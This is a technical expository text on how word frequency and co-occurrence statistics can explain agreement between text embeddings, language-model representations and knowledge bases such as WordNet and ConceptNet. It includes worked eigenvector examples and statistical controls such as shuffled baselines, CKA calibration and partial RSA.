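Common words tend to have more meanings, and this is reflected in WordNet's sense counts. In *Polysemy and Brevity versus Frequency in Language*, Casas, Hernández-Fernández and colleagues (2019) studied 16,286 English words that adults used in recorded conversations with children. The words' frequency in Wikipedia had a rank correlation of 0.42 with their number of WordNet senses. For Dutch and Spanish, the correlations were between 0.36 and 0.40.

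Extra senses can shorten the distance between two words, because many analysts define it as the shortest path between any sense of one and any sense of the other. Two words with eight senses each have 64 possible pairs of senses, while two words with one sense each have only one. Frequent words tend to have more senses, so they will tend to come out close to each other, as they do in skip-gram. Using only one sense per word avoids this effect.

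In *The Large-Scale Structure of Semantic Networks*, Steyvers and Tenenbaum found that common words also had more connections than rare ones in WordNet, the 1911 edition of Roget's thesaurus, and a network of word associations from more than 6,000 people. In all three, most words had few connections and a small number had very many.

Their figures also imply a correlation between degree and frequency. People recognise a string of letters as a word faster if it has more connections in WordNet (a correlation of −0.464 with reaction time) and if it is more frequent (−0.511). Controlling for frequency shrinks the correlation for connections to −0.274. Solving the partial-correlation formula with these three numbers gives a correlation of about 0.5 between WordNet degree and frequency, both on logarithmic scales. The same calculation gives a little under 0.3 for Roget's. These are estimates, because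 the three correlations come from slightly different sets of words. The WordNet value is also not independent of the finding about senses, because a word's connections in this network run mainly to its senses. The biggest hubs are verbs with many meanings, such as *break*, *run* and *make*.

The evidence for ConceptNet is less direct. *Commonsense Reasoning and Large Network Analysis* (2013) lists the best-connected English concepts in version 4. They are everyday words, including *person* with 19,172 edges, *child* with 1,500, *food* with 1,042 and *cat* with 1,010. But *cake* has more edges (760) than *game* (588), although *game* is much more common in text. The number of edges evidently depended both on word frequency and on what the volunteers chose to describe.

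The link is much tighter in networks built directly from text by connecting words that occur together. *The effect of linguistic constraints on the large scale organization of language* (2011) reports that frequency explained 89% of the variation in degree in such a network, and the same share in a randomised one. A graph extracted automatically from text could therefore reflect word frequencies without recording any meaning.

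Word frequency also correlates with the type of edge. Speer and colleagues note that ConceptNet's specific relations, such as *UsedFor* and *HasPrerequisite*, tend to connect common words, while general relations like *Synonym* and *RelatedTo* make up most of the edges between rarer words. General relations also account for far more edges overall. Shen and Kejriwal (2020), in *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base*, randomly sampled 4 million triples from version 5.7. Over a million used *RelatedTo*, and only 2,146 used *CapableOf*.

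Path length doesn't reflect this difference, but a graph embedding may. *Synonym* and *RelatedTo* hold in both directions. If the graph stores both, TransE has to make $h + r$ close to $t$ and $t + r$ close to $h$. Adding the two conditions gives $2r \approx 0$, so the relation vector is close to zero and the linked words end up in nearly the same place. *UsedFor* holds in one direction only, so its vector can be long and *car* can be far from *driving*. Rare words should therefore be closer to the words they are linked to than common words are, regardless of meaning.

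### Node degree in graph embeddings

Several studies have found that graph embeddings reflect a node's degree (its number of edges), mostly by testing how well the embeddings predict missing edges. *Toward Degree Bias in Embedding-Based Knowledge Graph Completion* (2023) used FB15K-237, an extract of the general-purpose knowledge base Freebase. A model's accuracy at predicting the object of a triple rose sharply with the number of edges pointing to the correct object. *A Survey on Knowledge Graph Structure and Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) describes the usual explanation, that nodes with few edges give the model less to learn from.

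A model can represent the effect of degree outside the geometry. *Pseudo-Riemannian Embedding Models for Multi-Relational Graph Representations* (2022) describes a model that gives each node a popularity term separate from its position. On Hetionet, a biomedical graph, the popularity part of the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with degree, while the position part had almost none (−0.05). TransE has no such term, so any influence of degree has to go into the vectors.

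The effect can also reverse. In *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2020), which tested the method node2vec on a network of scientists who had written papers together, edges were predicted better for nodes with few connections. Node2vec learns from random walks and starts the same number at every node, so it covers a small neighbourhood more thoroughly than a large one.

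In the comparison of image and language models, the most common words matched worst. Common words have more senses, which may outweigh the benefit of having more data on them. Text and graph embeddings therefore might not match better on common words, even if both have more data on them. An analyst has to measure the effect of frequency on agreement for each pair of sources.

### Concreteness, length and spelling

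Frequency is one of several properties of single words that could produce a match. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) compared four of them: frequency, length, spelling, and concreteness, which is how closely a word's meaning relates to the senses (*table* is more concrete than *justice*). They showed 40 people sets of three German nouns, drawn from a list of 40, and asked which was the odd one out. They used the answers to calculate how similar people found each pair of nouns. They then ran RSA between five embeddings, the human similarities, and the differences between nouns in each property.

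| Embedding | Human judgements | Concreteness | Frequency | Length | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| word2vec | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| BERT base | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| BERT large | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.06 |

The influence of frequency was strongest in the two BERT models, weak in the static embeddings and absent in GPT-2, whose vectors instead showed a slight effect of word length.

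Word frequency was not much of a common cause in Iaia and colleagues' study, because it hardly affected the human judgements. Partial correlations linked those judgements to concreteness (0.53) but not to frequency, length or spelling. Concreteness affected both the judgements and the vectors. When the researchers removed from the vectors whatever a linear model could predict from concreteness, the match with the human judgements fell by 20.6% on average. Removing any of the other three properties lowered it by less than 7.6%.

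A knowledge base could differ from people on both counts. Its edges and senses vary with word frequency, so frequency could be a common cause for a knowledge base even though it wasn't for people. Concreteness probably matters too, since WordNet's noun hierarchy divides near the top into physical and abstract things. But concreteness is part of a word's meaning, so a match based on it contains some information about meaning, if only along one broad dimension.

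The table also gives a rough idea of how much agreement frequency can produce. In the linear example, one shared statistic produced a correlation equal to the product of its correlations with the two sides. If differences in frequency correlated 0.5 with distances in a knowledge base, which would be a strong effect, they would contribute about 0.10 to the agreement with BERT large, 0.04 with FastText and nothing with GPT-2. These contributions could be larger for a list of 20,000 words, because Iaia and colleagues' 40 nouns cover a narrower range of frequencies than ordinary text does.

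## Word co-occurrence as a shared cause

Quigley's scrambled-text experiments suggest that the local geometry of static embeddings depends mostly on which words occur together and little on how common each word is. Co-occurrence is therefore a stronger candidate than frequency for explaining why text embeddings match knowledge bases. It is also easier to study, because one can roughly calculate word2vec's vectors from the pair counts alone.

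### From pair counts to vectors

Word2vec's skip-gram model learns by predicting a word's neighbours. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that, in the ideal solution, the dot product of a word's input vector and a neighbour's output vector equals the pair's PMI minus $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of random words drawn for each real neighbour. In effect, training compresses a table of PMI values without ever building the table.

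Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, work with a close relative of that table:

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ co-occur, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. An entry is close to the PMI when a pair co-occurs at about the chance rate, but it always lies between −2 and 2. In the small corpus used earlier to illustrate PMI, *dog* and *bark* co-occurred 20 times, compared with 0.5 expected by chance, so their entry is 19.5 / 10.25, or 1.90. *Dog* and *engine* co-occurred once, compared with two expected by chance, so their entry is −0.67. A pair that never co-occurs has an entry of −2 and a PMI of minus infinity.

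An eigenvector of this table is a list of numbers, one per word, that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table. The factor by which it grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector is a pattern across the vocabulary, for example positive for plants and negative for animals, and a large eigenvalue means that the pattern accounts for a lot of the table. If $\phi_\mu(i)$ is the entry for word $i$ in eigenvector $\mu$, and $\lambda_\mu$ is the eigenvalue, the word's vector is approximately

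$$w_i \approx \left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,\phi_1(i),\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\,\phi_2(i),\ \ldots,\ \sqrt{\lambda_d}\,\phi_d(i)\right)$$

with the eigenvalues in descending order. An embedding with 300 dimensions keeps the 300 strongest patterns and drops the rest. Trained vectors may be a rotated version of these, which makes no difference to RSA or CKA. The formula assumes one vector per word and a squared-error version of the training goal. Real word2vec has separate input and output vectors, and for that case Karkada and colleagues replace each eigenvalue by its absolute value.

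If the embedding keeps every dimension and the table has no negative eigenvalues, the dot product of two word vectors is exactly the pair's entry in the table. With fewer dimensions, it also depends on how both words co-occur with the rest of the vocabulary.

### Co-occurrence and distance in WordNet

Nava and Wyart used this formula to ask what embedding would result if words that are closer in WordNet co-occur more often. They first checked that such words do co-occur more often in English Wikipedia, counting word pairs up to 16 words apart, with more weight for pairs nearer each other in the text, and linking 11,735 nouns to WordNet. The average entry of $M^\star$ was positive for nouns close together in WordNet and fell towards zero within a few steps, following the curve $f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$, where $d$ is the number of steps between them. It also fell with distance among pairs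 whose nearest common ancestor was at the same depth, so the decline isn't just a contrast between general and specific branches.

They then assumed that every pair at the same distance has exactly the average entry for that distance, and that the entry shrinks as distance grows. For a regular tree, in which all nodes at a given level have the same number of children, they proved that this assumption determines the order of the main patterns. The strongest pattern has the same sign for every word and varies only with depth. Among the patterns that separate branches, the broadest split has the largest eigenvalue, followed by the splits inside each branch.

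The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping the plant and animal branches leaves every distance in the tree unchanged. If a pattern is positive on plants and equally negative on animals, the two contributions cancel for any word outside both branches, so multiplying the pattern by the table gives another of the same kind. The calculation for a small subtree is also contained in the calculation for a larger one, so a finer split can't have a larger leading eigenvalue than a broader one.

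Real WordNet branches are irregular. Nava and Wyart treat the irregularities as noise around the ideal case, and their theorem doesn't cover them.

### The organism tree worked by hand

Their example has seven nodes. *Organism* divides into *plant* and *animal*, *plant* into *flower* and *tree*, and *animal* into *bird* and *fish*. The fitted curve gives these entries:

| Steps apart | Example | Entry $f(d)$ | Implied co-occurrence, relative to chance |
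|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird–bird | 1.967 | 120 times |
| 1 | bird–animal | 0.572 | 1.80 times |
| 2 | bird–fish | 0.166 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | bird–plant | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | bird–flower | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

The bird–fish split, the easiest to calculate, gives *bird* a weight of 1, *fish* a weight of −1 and every other word zero. Multiplying by the table gives *bird* 1.967 − 0.166, or 1.80, and *fish* −1.80. Every other word is equally far from both, so it stays at zero. The multiplication has scaled every weight by 1.80, so that is the eigenvalue. The flower–tree split has the same eigenvalue for the same reason.

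For the plant–animal split, give *plant* a weight of $a$, and *flower* and *tree* a weight of $b$ each. The animal branch gets the same weights with a minus sign, and *organism* gets zero. The pattern keeps its shape if

$$\lambda a = [f(0)-f(2)]\,a + 2[f(1)-f(3)]\,b = 1.801\,a + 1.047\,b$$
$$\lambda b = [f(1)-f(3)]\,a + [f(0)+f(2)-2f(4)]\,b = 0.524\,a + 2.105\,b$$

The larger solution is $\lambda = 2.71$, with $b = 0.87a$. The broad split therefore accounts for about one and a half times as much of the table as either finer split, mainly because it involves six words instead of two.

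The full list of eigenvalues is 3.47, 2.71, 1.80, 1.80, 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06. The first belongs to a pattern that varies only with depth. The 1.73 belongs to a second depth pattern, and it is so close to the 1.80s of the two finer splits that a little noise in the counts could mix the three patterns. Noise is much less likely to mix the plant–animal split with another pattern, because its eigenvalue of 2.71 is far from the others.

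The same table gives the distances between the word vectors. If the embedding keeps every dimension, the squared distance between two words is $2[f(0)-f(d)]$, which grows with every step between them in WordNet. The rank correlation between the embedding's distances and WordNet's path lengths is then exactly 1, so an embedding derived only from idealised pair counts can get a perfect RSA score against WordNet.

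Real scores should be far lower because the differences in distance are small. *Bird* is 1.90 from *fish* and 1.98 from *flower*, and ordinary variation in the counts could easily reverse that order. The broad patterns are less sensitive to this variation because each one averages over many pairs.

### Tests on sampled subtrees

To test the prediction more widely, Nava and Wyart sampled 15-word trees from WordNet in which every word above the bottom level has two children. Twenty-one root words had enough descendants, and each contributed up to 5,000 trees. For each tree they compared the leading patterns in the word vectors with those that the fitted curve predicts, using the score

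$$g(k) = \frac{1}{k}\lVert U_k^\top V_k\rVert_F^2$$

where $U_k$ and $V_k$ hold the top $k$ eigenvectors on the two sides. The score is 1 if the two sets span the same space, and averages $k/15$ for a random set. Comparing whole sets is necessary because the bird–fish and flower–tree splits have equal eigenvalues, so any mixture of the two is as good a solution as the pure splits.

The real vectors beat two null baselines, one that gave the tree positions random vectors from the whole vocabulary and one that kept each tree's own 15 vectors but shuffled their positions. This held for both the word2vec-style vectors and the unembeddings of the language model Gemma 2B, the vectors it uses to score each possible next token. The result also held with a different decay curve. With seven-word trees, 144 roots qualified, and most still beat the shuffled baseline, the stricter of the two.

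The word2vec result is weaker than it sounds because Nava and Wyart did not train word2vec. They computed the vectors from their Wikipedia counts with the eigenvector formula. Their test shows that real counts are regular enough for the predicted patterns to appear despite the noise, but it couldn't have revealed a problem with the formula.

The Gemma result is more impressive because the curve came from Wikipedia counts, while the vectors came from a language model trained on 3 trillion tokens to predict the next token. The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama 3.2 1B, which the researchers tested by feeding in each word alone, but it was still stronger than in the shuffles. The theory therefore fits the model's output vocabulary better than its internal processing.

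### Near-orthogonal concepts

Other researchers had already found hierarchical geometry in language models and explained it by what the model has to do. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a concept is a direction in the model's space, and that moving along it should change that concept without changing others. Changing *bird* to *fish* should change the kind of animal without making the model's output any less likely to be about an animal. The step from *animal* to *bird* should therefore be orthogonal (at right angles) to the vector for *animal*. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 WordNet concepts in Gemma and found roughly this arrangement.

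Nava and Wyart ran the same test on vectors built only from their fitted curve. The steps from parent to child were again close to orthogonal to the parent, but steps from a randomly chosen parent were not. Nava and Wyart concluded that the pattern need not reflect any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

The organism tree shows how this happens. As a simplification, let the vector for the concept *animal* be the average of the vectors for the words *animal*, *bird* and *fish*. The step from this average to *bird* is almost at a right angle to the average itself, with a cosine of −0.04. Replacing *animal* with *plant*, the wrong parent, gives a cosine of −0.56.

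But a meaningless concept made from *bird*, *flower* and *tree* also gives −0.04 for *bird*. When a concept's vector is the average of its members, the members' deviations from it are orthogonal to it on average, whatever the vectors are. The true parent therefore passes the test partly because its average includes the child's vector, and the random parent fails because its average leaves that vector out.

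*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique published on the blog track of the conference where Park and colleagues presented their paper, argues more broadly that the orthogonality is trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. Park and colleagues had first whitened the language-model vectors, which evens out their spread in all directions, and the critique reports that random, untrained unembeddings show the same geometry after this step. If that is right, near-orthogonality is poor evidence for the functional explanation, and equally poor evidence for the statistical one when reproduced from co-occurrence.

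Two of Nava and Wyart's other results don't have this weakness. First, shuffling the vectors within a tree removes the order of the splits. Second, words left out when estimating a concept's vector still point along it more than random words do. The second result shouldn't hold for a random group of words, since the words have nothing in common, but it held for both Gemma and the co-occurrence vectors.

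The functional explanation could still be right about how the model uses its geometry. Testing it requires changing a vector inside a running model, which Nava and Wyart didn't do. The steering experiments by Sakata and colleagues are more relevant, but their results were mixed. Both explanations could also be true, since training could produce a layout from word statistics that the model then learns to use. Nava and Wyart say that function does not drive the organisation, but their results support only the weaker claim that one can predict much of it without considering function.

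### Calendars and maps

Pair counts can also produce structures other than hierarchies. Karkada and colleagues studied words that have a position in time or space, such as months, years and US states. They assumed that how often two such words co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are in time or space. *January* and *March* should then have the same entry in the table as *June* and *August*.

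For months, which wrap around, the eigenvectors of such a table are waves. The two strongest each complete one cycle a year, a quarter of a cycle apart, and together they place the months around a circle. Weaker patterns complete two cycles, three cycles and so on. If the year runs from −1 to 1 and co-occurrence falls off exponentially with a length scale of $\sigma$, the size of the wave with $n$ cycles is proportional to

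$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2 n^2}}$$

when there are many evenly spaced words. With $\sigma$ = 1, or half a year, the two-cycle wave is about half the size of the one-cycle wave. A plot of the two strongest dimensions therefore shows a clean circle, and the smaller waves add ripples in the others. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open, rippled curve.

The predictions matched both the vectors that Karkada and colleagues calculated from Wikipedia counts and the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B. The 48 contiguous states have no exact formula because they are unevenly spaced, but a numerical version of the prediction gave the same broad, slowly varying patterns across the map as the word vectors and two Gemma models did. Knowledge bases such as Wikidata store dates and coordinates, so an embedding could closely match Wikidata's locations for the states simply because writers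 mention nearby states together.

The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, where the geometry reflects what people write about rather than the calendar. Karkada and colleagues attribute the kinks to the many Wikipedia articles about those wars, which make some years more alike than their dates would suggest.

They also tested what happens when the obvious statistics are missing. They reset the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the chance level, then recalculated 1,000-dimensional vectors for the 25,000 most common words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors came close to the month-to-month statistics that the researchers had removed. (They left *May* out when finding the circle, because of its other meaning.)

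The months still form a circle without the counts of how often they appear with each other, because many other words are seasonal. *Ski* appears with *December* more than with *August*, and *beach* does the opposite. Removing the month-to-month counts changed only 144 entries in a table of 625 million, so the main patterns barely moved. In a smaller test, the researchers used just the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, again without the month-to-month counts, and recovered the circle. They could not recover it when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words *one* to *seventeen*.

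Controlling for how often *January* and *February* appear together would therefore leave most of the influence of co-occurrence in place. As with *sofa* and *couch*, a control also has to account for the neighbouring words that the two words share.

### Knowledge-graph relations as patterns of PMI

Trees and calendars describe how near words are to each other, but knowledge graphs also record how the words are related. Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2019), in *Interpreting Knowledge Graph Relation Representation from Word Embeddings*, argue that each kind of relation produces its own pattern in the words' PMI values. They assume that a word's features, such as its meaning, determine both which words it appears near and which facts are true of it.

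They sort relations into three types by comparing the two words' full lists of PMI values:

- *Relatedness*: the lists match for some neighbours. *Milk* and *cheese* both appear near words to do with dairy and breakfast.
- *Specialisation*: one word keeps the other's neighbours and adds more. *King* has the associations of *man* plus those of *royal*. The *is a* relation belongs here.
- *Context shift*: some neighbours drop out and others come in, as between a whole and its part.

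Each type requires a different operation on the vectors. To test relatedness, a model has to multiply by a matrix that picks out the shared dimensions and ignores the rest. To add or remove associations, it has to add a vector. TransE only adds, so it should do badly, and a model that can both multiply and add should do best.

Allen and colleagues tested this on models trained on graphs alone, without text. For WN18RR, a set of WordNet triples, they measured how often the right answer was among a model's top ten. MuRE, which multiplies and adds, scored 57%, and TransE scored 38%. As predicted, every model did best on the relatedness relations. TuckER, which only multiplies, learned matrices that were much more symmetric for those relations than for the rest, as the theory requires. On a second graph, NELL-995, MuRE and TuckER both scored 52%.

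This is suggestive but indirect evidence that graph embeddings and text embeddings share some structure. The relatedness relations in WordNet mostly hold in both directions, which might make them easier to learn for reasons unconnected with PMI. The paper also describes the conditions as necessary but not sufficient, so two words can have the right pattern of PMI without the relation holding between them.

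The weakest result was for *is a*, the relation that matters most for comparisons with WordNet. It made up 40% of the triples, yet MuRE scored only 28% on it and TransE 2%. The authors suspect that long chains of *is a* are hard for all such models. The result is consistent with Nava and Wyart, because putting *bird* in the animal branch is much easier than choosing its exact parent from about 41,000 entries. But it means that a good match on the overall layout is weak evidence that a model has captured individual relations.

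### Counts in a language model's training data

The evidence so far starts from static vectors or compares language models with them. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined the training data of three language models, OLMo 1B, OLMo 7B and GPT-J. For 24 kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, they counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same stretch of training text.

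For each kind of fact, they estimated one linear map from the model's internal vector for the subject to its vector for the object. To test the map, they used it to edit the vector for, say, Miles Davis, and checked whether the model then said he played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The success rate of these edits correlated more strongly with how often the subjects and objects co-occurred (0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects (0.66) or the objects (0.59).

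The edits worked more than 90% of the time on average once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times in the training data for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. How early in training a relation reached the threshold made no difference. The smallest model needed the most examples, so the counts alone don't determine the geometry. Three models are too few to establish how the threshold depends on size.

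The relation between stars and their constellations was an exception. OLMo 7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. These pairs had co-occurred about 21 times on average. The model evidently encoded most of the facts without arranging them in this simple way.

The study is correlational. Common relations might also be simpler, or people might state them in more uniform sentences, and either could produce a good linear map. Training the same model on text with the counts altered would separate the effect of the counts from these other explanations. Still, the result extends the link between counts and geometry from static vectors to a language model's internal representations.

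### Sufficiency and its limits

Together, these studies are strong evidence that co-occurrence is enough to produce much of the geometry that embeddings share with knowledge bases, but they don't show that a large language model gets the geometry only from co-occurrence.

The Gemma test can't settle whether co-occurrence is the cause, because Nava and Wyart's predicted table is just WordNet distances put through a decreasing function. Anything that made Gemma's vectors more alike for WordNet neighbours would raise the score, whether it was pair counts, whole sentences or deeper knowledge of biology. A sharper test would use pairs that co-occur much more or less than their WordNet distance predicts, which the theory treats as noise. Gemma's vectors following the counts for those pairs would favour co-occurrence, whereas a match with WordNet would mean there must be another cause.

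The order of the splits isn't specific to text either. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) analyses simple networks trained to map inputs to outputs. In its example, the animal–plant dimension also explains more of the training data than the bird–fish or flower–tree dimension, and the network learns it sooner. Many kinds of hierarchical data should have this effect, so even without any contribution from word counts, a graph embedding of WordNet might show the same broad-to-fine order as a text embedding.

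Some theoretical work suggests that statistics matter in language models too. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified version of their training and finds that concepts emerge as the principal components of the training data's statistics. But a model that predicts the next word learns from the whole preceding context, which contains far more information than pair counts do.

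The clearest sign that language models go beyond pair counts is how they handle ambiguity. In static vectors, *May* is out of line with the other months because of its other meaning. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a sentence that made the meaning clear, the circle of months became rounder from layer to layer. Pair counts can't explain that improvement, since a word's counts are the same in every sentence. Some of the geometry also has a more mundane origin in tokenization. Gemma splits numbers into digits, so years that end in the same digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have similar representations.

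### Why WordNet neighbours co-occur

Nava and Wyart show that words close in WordNet co-occur more often. Their theory can take this as given, but we need to know why it happens to tell whether text embeddings and knowledge bases share an origin.

Several reasons are plausible. Birds and fish are both animals that people hunt, eat and keep, so they appear in writing on the same topics. Writers also use a general word to refer back to a specific one, as when an article mentions an owl and then calls it "the bird". And the counts come from Wikipedia, where writers usually open an article by saying what kind of thing its subject is. This puts a word close to its parent term in the text, and could account for some of the increase from 1.18 times the chance rate for siblings to 1.80 times for parent and child.

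If shared topics explain the curve, the counts reflect how the world is arranged, and the embedding reached a WordNet-like layout by a different method from the lexicographers'. If definitions explain it, people have written "an owl is a bird" in both the text and WordNet, and the embedding has picked up a taxonomy that was already in the text. WordNet took little from text corpora, so for it the counts are probably an effect of the shared cause, but for a graph that software extracted from text, co-occurrence could itself be a cause.

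Repeating the pair counts in novels or recorded conversation, which contain few definitions, would help distinguish these explanations. If parent and child terms still co-occurred well above chance there, Wikipedia's opening sentences could not be the main reason.

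## Statistical controls for shared corpus statistics

Word frequency and co-occurrence can each make a text embedding agree with a knowledge base. An analyst can estimate how much of a match they explain by comparing the match with a null baseline that keeps the suspected statistic, or by subtracting the statistic from both sources and measuring the match that remains. Some of these controls are much weaker than others, and a match that passes a weak one may still come entirely from shared text.

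### Shuffled labels and the chance level of CKA

The simplest baseline shuffles the word labels on one side. It tests only whether the two sources are related at all. DBpedia would pass this test against vectors trained on Wikipedia, as the five words positioned by frequency alone did.

Analysts still need the test, because some measures score well above zero when there is no link at all. In linear CKA, the problem lies on the diagonals of the two similarity tables, which hold each word's inner product with itself. These entries are positive and stay on the diagonal whatever the shuffle, so they always add to the match. For $N$ words and unrelated vectors that vary equally in all directions, Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected squared overlap is $d_x d_y/(N-1)$, where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the numbers of dimensions. Dividing by the usual size of CKA's denominator gives a chance level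 of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_x\,d_y}{(N+d_x)(N+d_y)}}$$

For language-model vectors with 4,096 dimensions and graph vectors with 200, the CKA score expected by chance is 0.37 with 1,000 words and 0.04 with 20,000. Real vectors vary more in some directions than in others, which usually lowers the chance level, but it still rises with the number of dimensions. A larger model can therefore get a higher CKA score just because its vectors have more dimensions.

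Other measures avoid this artefact. The expected overlap between two unrelated lists of $k$ nearest neighbours is $k/(N-1)$, whatever the width of the vectors. A rank correlation over word pairs averages exactly zero across all shuffles. The retrieval test used by Christiansen and colleagues has a fixed guessing rate, so the artefact can't explain why larger models did better on it.

Gröger and colleagues correct for the chance level by shuffling the labels 200 times, adding the real score to the shuffled ones, and taking a threshold $\tau$ that no more than 5% of these scores exceed. The calibrated score is

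$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

where $s$ is the raw score and $s_{\max}$ the highest possible one. A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17, while a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.25. Calibration can thus reverse the order of two models.

Studies that report only the best-matching layer need a further correction, because a model with more layers is more likely to get a high score by chance. The correction applies each shuffle of the labels to all the layers and records the best score, just as for the real labels.

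Gröger and colleagues compared image models with language models on 1,024 pictures and their accompanying texts. After the correction, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for overlap among the ten nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Even a calibrated score can show only that some relationship exists.

### Shuffling within frequency bands

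A stricter baseline preserves the suspected statistic and randomizes everything else. To test for frequency, the analyst groups words of similar frequency and shuffles labels only within each group. *Dog* might get the graph vector of another common word, but never that of *oboe*. The shuffled scores then include most of the agreement that frequency produces, and the real score has to exceed them.

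The bands have to be narrow. Suppose that thousands of words are spread evenly between 100 and a million occurrences on a logarithmic scale, and that frequency alone determines every distance in both sources, as in the five-word example. The correlation before shuffling is then 1. With ten equal bands, the shuffled correlations average about 0.97, so nearly all of the match is correctly attributed to frequency. With only two bands, they average 0.50, and an analyst might wrongly attribute the rest to meaning.

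Bands can combine frequency with other properties. Concreteness is a good candidate because it mattered more than frequency in Iaia and colleagues' study, and the number of senses is another. But the groups shrink quickly as properties are added. Five levels each of frequency, concreteness and number of senses make 125 groups, with an average of 160 words per group in a list of 20,000.

The same idea works for retrieval. If Christiansen and colleagues had divided their 4,000 test words into ten equal frequency bands and searched only within each word's own band, each word would have had 400 candidates. Random guessing would then place the correct match in the top 50 12.5% of the time, and differences in frequency between bands could not explain a higher score.

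Frequency alone can't explain a match that beats the baseline of shuffling within frequency bands. Co-occurrence could still explain it, because shuffling within bands separates words that occur together, such as *dog* and *bark*, almost as thoroughly as a full shuffle does.

### Rewiring the graph

Another baseline rewires the knowledge graph but keeps each node's degree, the number of edges it has. The analyst picks two edges at random and exchanges their endpoints, so that *dog–animal* and *car–vehicle* become *dog–vehicle* and *car–animal*. After enough exchanges, each node's neighbours are arbitrary. The analyst then trains a new embedding on the rewired graph, using the original settings, and compares it with the text vectors. Any agreement that remains comes from degree, which tends to be higher for common words.

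Exchanges should involve edges of the same type, because ConceptNet's specific relations tend to connect common words, while its general relations tend to connect rarer ones. Mixing the types would remove a frequency effect that the baseline is supposed to keep. In a taxonomy, the analyst also has to reject exchanges that create loops or cut off branches.

This baseline can rule out the possibility that an embedding and a graph match only because popular nodes cluster in both, but it is easy to beat. A graph that puts *dog* near *cat* will usually match text better than one that puts *dog* near a random word, even if its makers extracted every edge from that text.

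Matching pairs controls for co-occurrence better than shuffling does. The analyst takes each linked pair, such as *owl* and *bird*, finds an unlinked pair with similar word frequencies and a similar PMI, and checks which pair is closer in the embedding. If the linked pairs are closer on average, frequency and direct co-occurrence can't fully explain the difference. Good matches are hard to find, however, because pairs with a very high PMI are often linked. Most analysts who want to use every pair use regression instead.

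### Partial RSA, step by step

Partial RSA applies the partial correlation to lists of distances:

1. For every pair of words, the analyst computes the distance in the embedding, the distance in the knowledge base, and a distance based on the suspected statistic. For PMI, a high value counts as a short distance.
2. Each list of distances is replaced by ranks.
3. A straight line predicts the embedding ranks from the ranks for the suspected statistic. Subtracting the predictions leaves the residuals, the part of the ranks that the statistic doesn't explain. The same is done for the knowledge base.
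4. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two lists of residuals.

The table adds invented co-occurrence ranks to the earlier four-word example.

| Pair | Embedding rank | Path rank | Co-occurrence rank | Embedding residual | Path residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | −1.17 | −0.97 |
| car–truck | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.29 |
| dog–car | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | −0.06 | 1.34 |
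| dog–truck | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | −0.83 | −0.03 |
| cat–car | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 1.06 | 0.66 |
| cat–truck | 6 | 4.5 | 6 | 0.29 | −0.71 |

An increase of one rank in co-occurrence predicts an increase of 0.89 in the embedding rank and 0.69 in the path rank. *Dog* and *car* are further apart in the taxonomy than co-occurrence predicts, so they have a large positive path residual, but their embedding residual is close to zero. Over the six pairs, the correlation falls from 0.83 to 0.36.

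The method can control for several suspected statistics at once by using all of them as predictors. Its main assumption is that the ranks are linearly related. If the relationship is curved, some of a statistic's influence stays in both sets of residuals and can make them correlate.

### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

Cui and colleagues developed a version of this method for comparing neural networks that process the same pictures. It subtracts a multiple of the pictures' own similarity table $K^0$ from each network's table $K$:

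$$dK = K - \hat\alpha K^0$$

Least squares sets $\hat\alpha$ separately for each network to make the entries left in $dK$ as small as possible overall. The analyst then compares the two corrected tables by CKA or RSA. A corrected table may not correspond to any set of vectors, so Cui and colleagues remove its negative eigenvalues before applying CKA.

The correction lowered the first-layer CKA from 0.99 to 0.43 for the two scrambled networks described earlier, and from 0.95 to 0.72 for the trained network and its fine-tuned copy. The trained network and its copy now score higher than the scrambled pair, as they should, but 0.43 is still high for two networks that should share little besides the pictures and their architecture. The correction is linear, so it may not have removed all the influence of the pictures.

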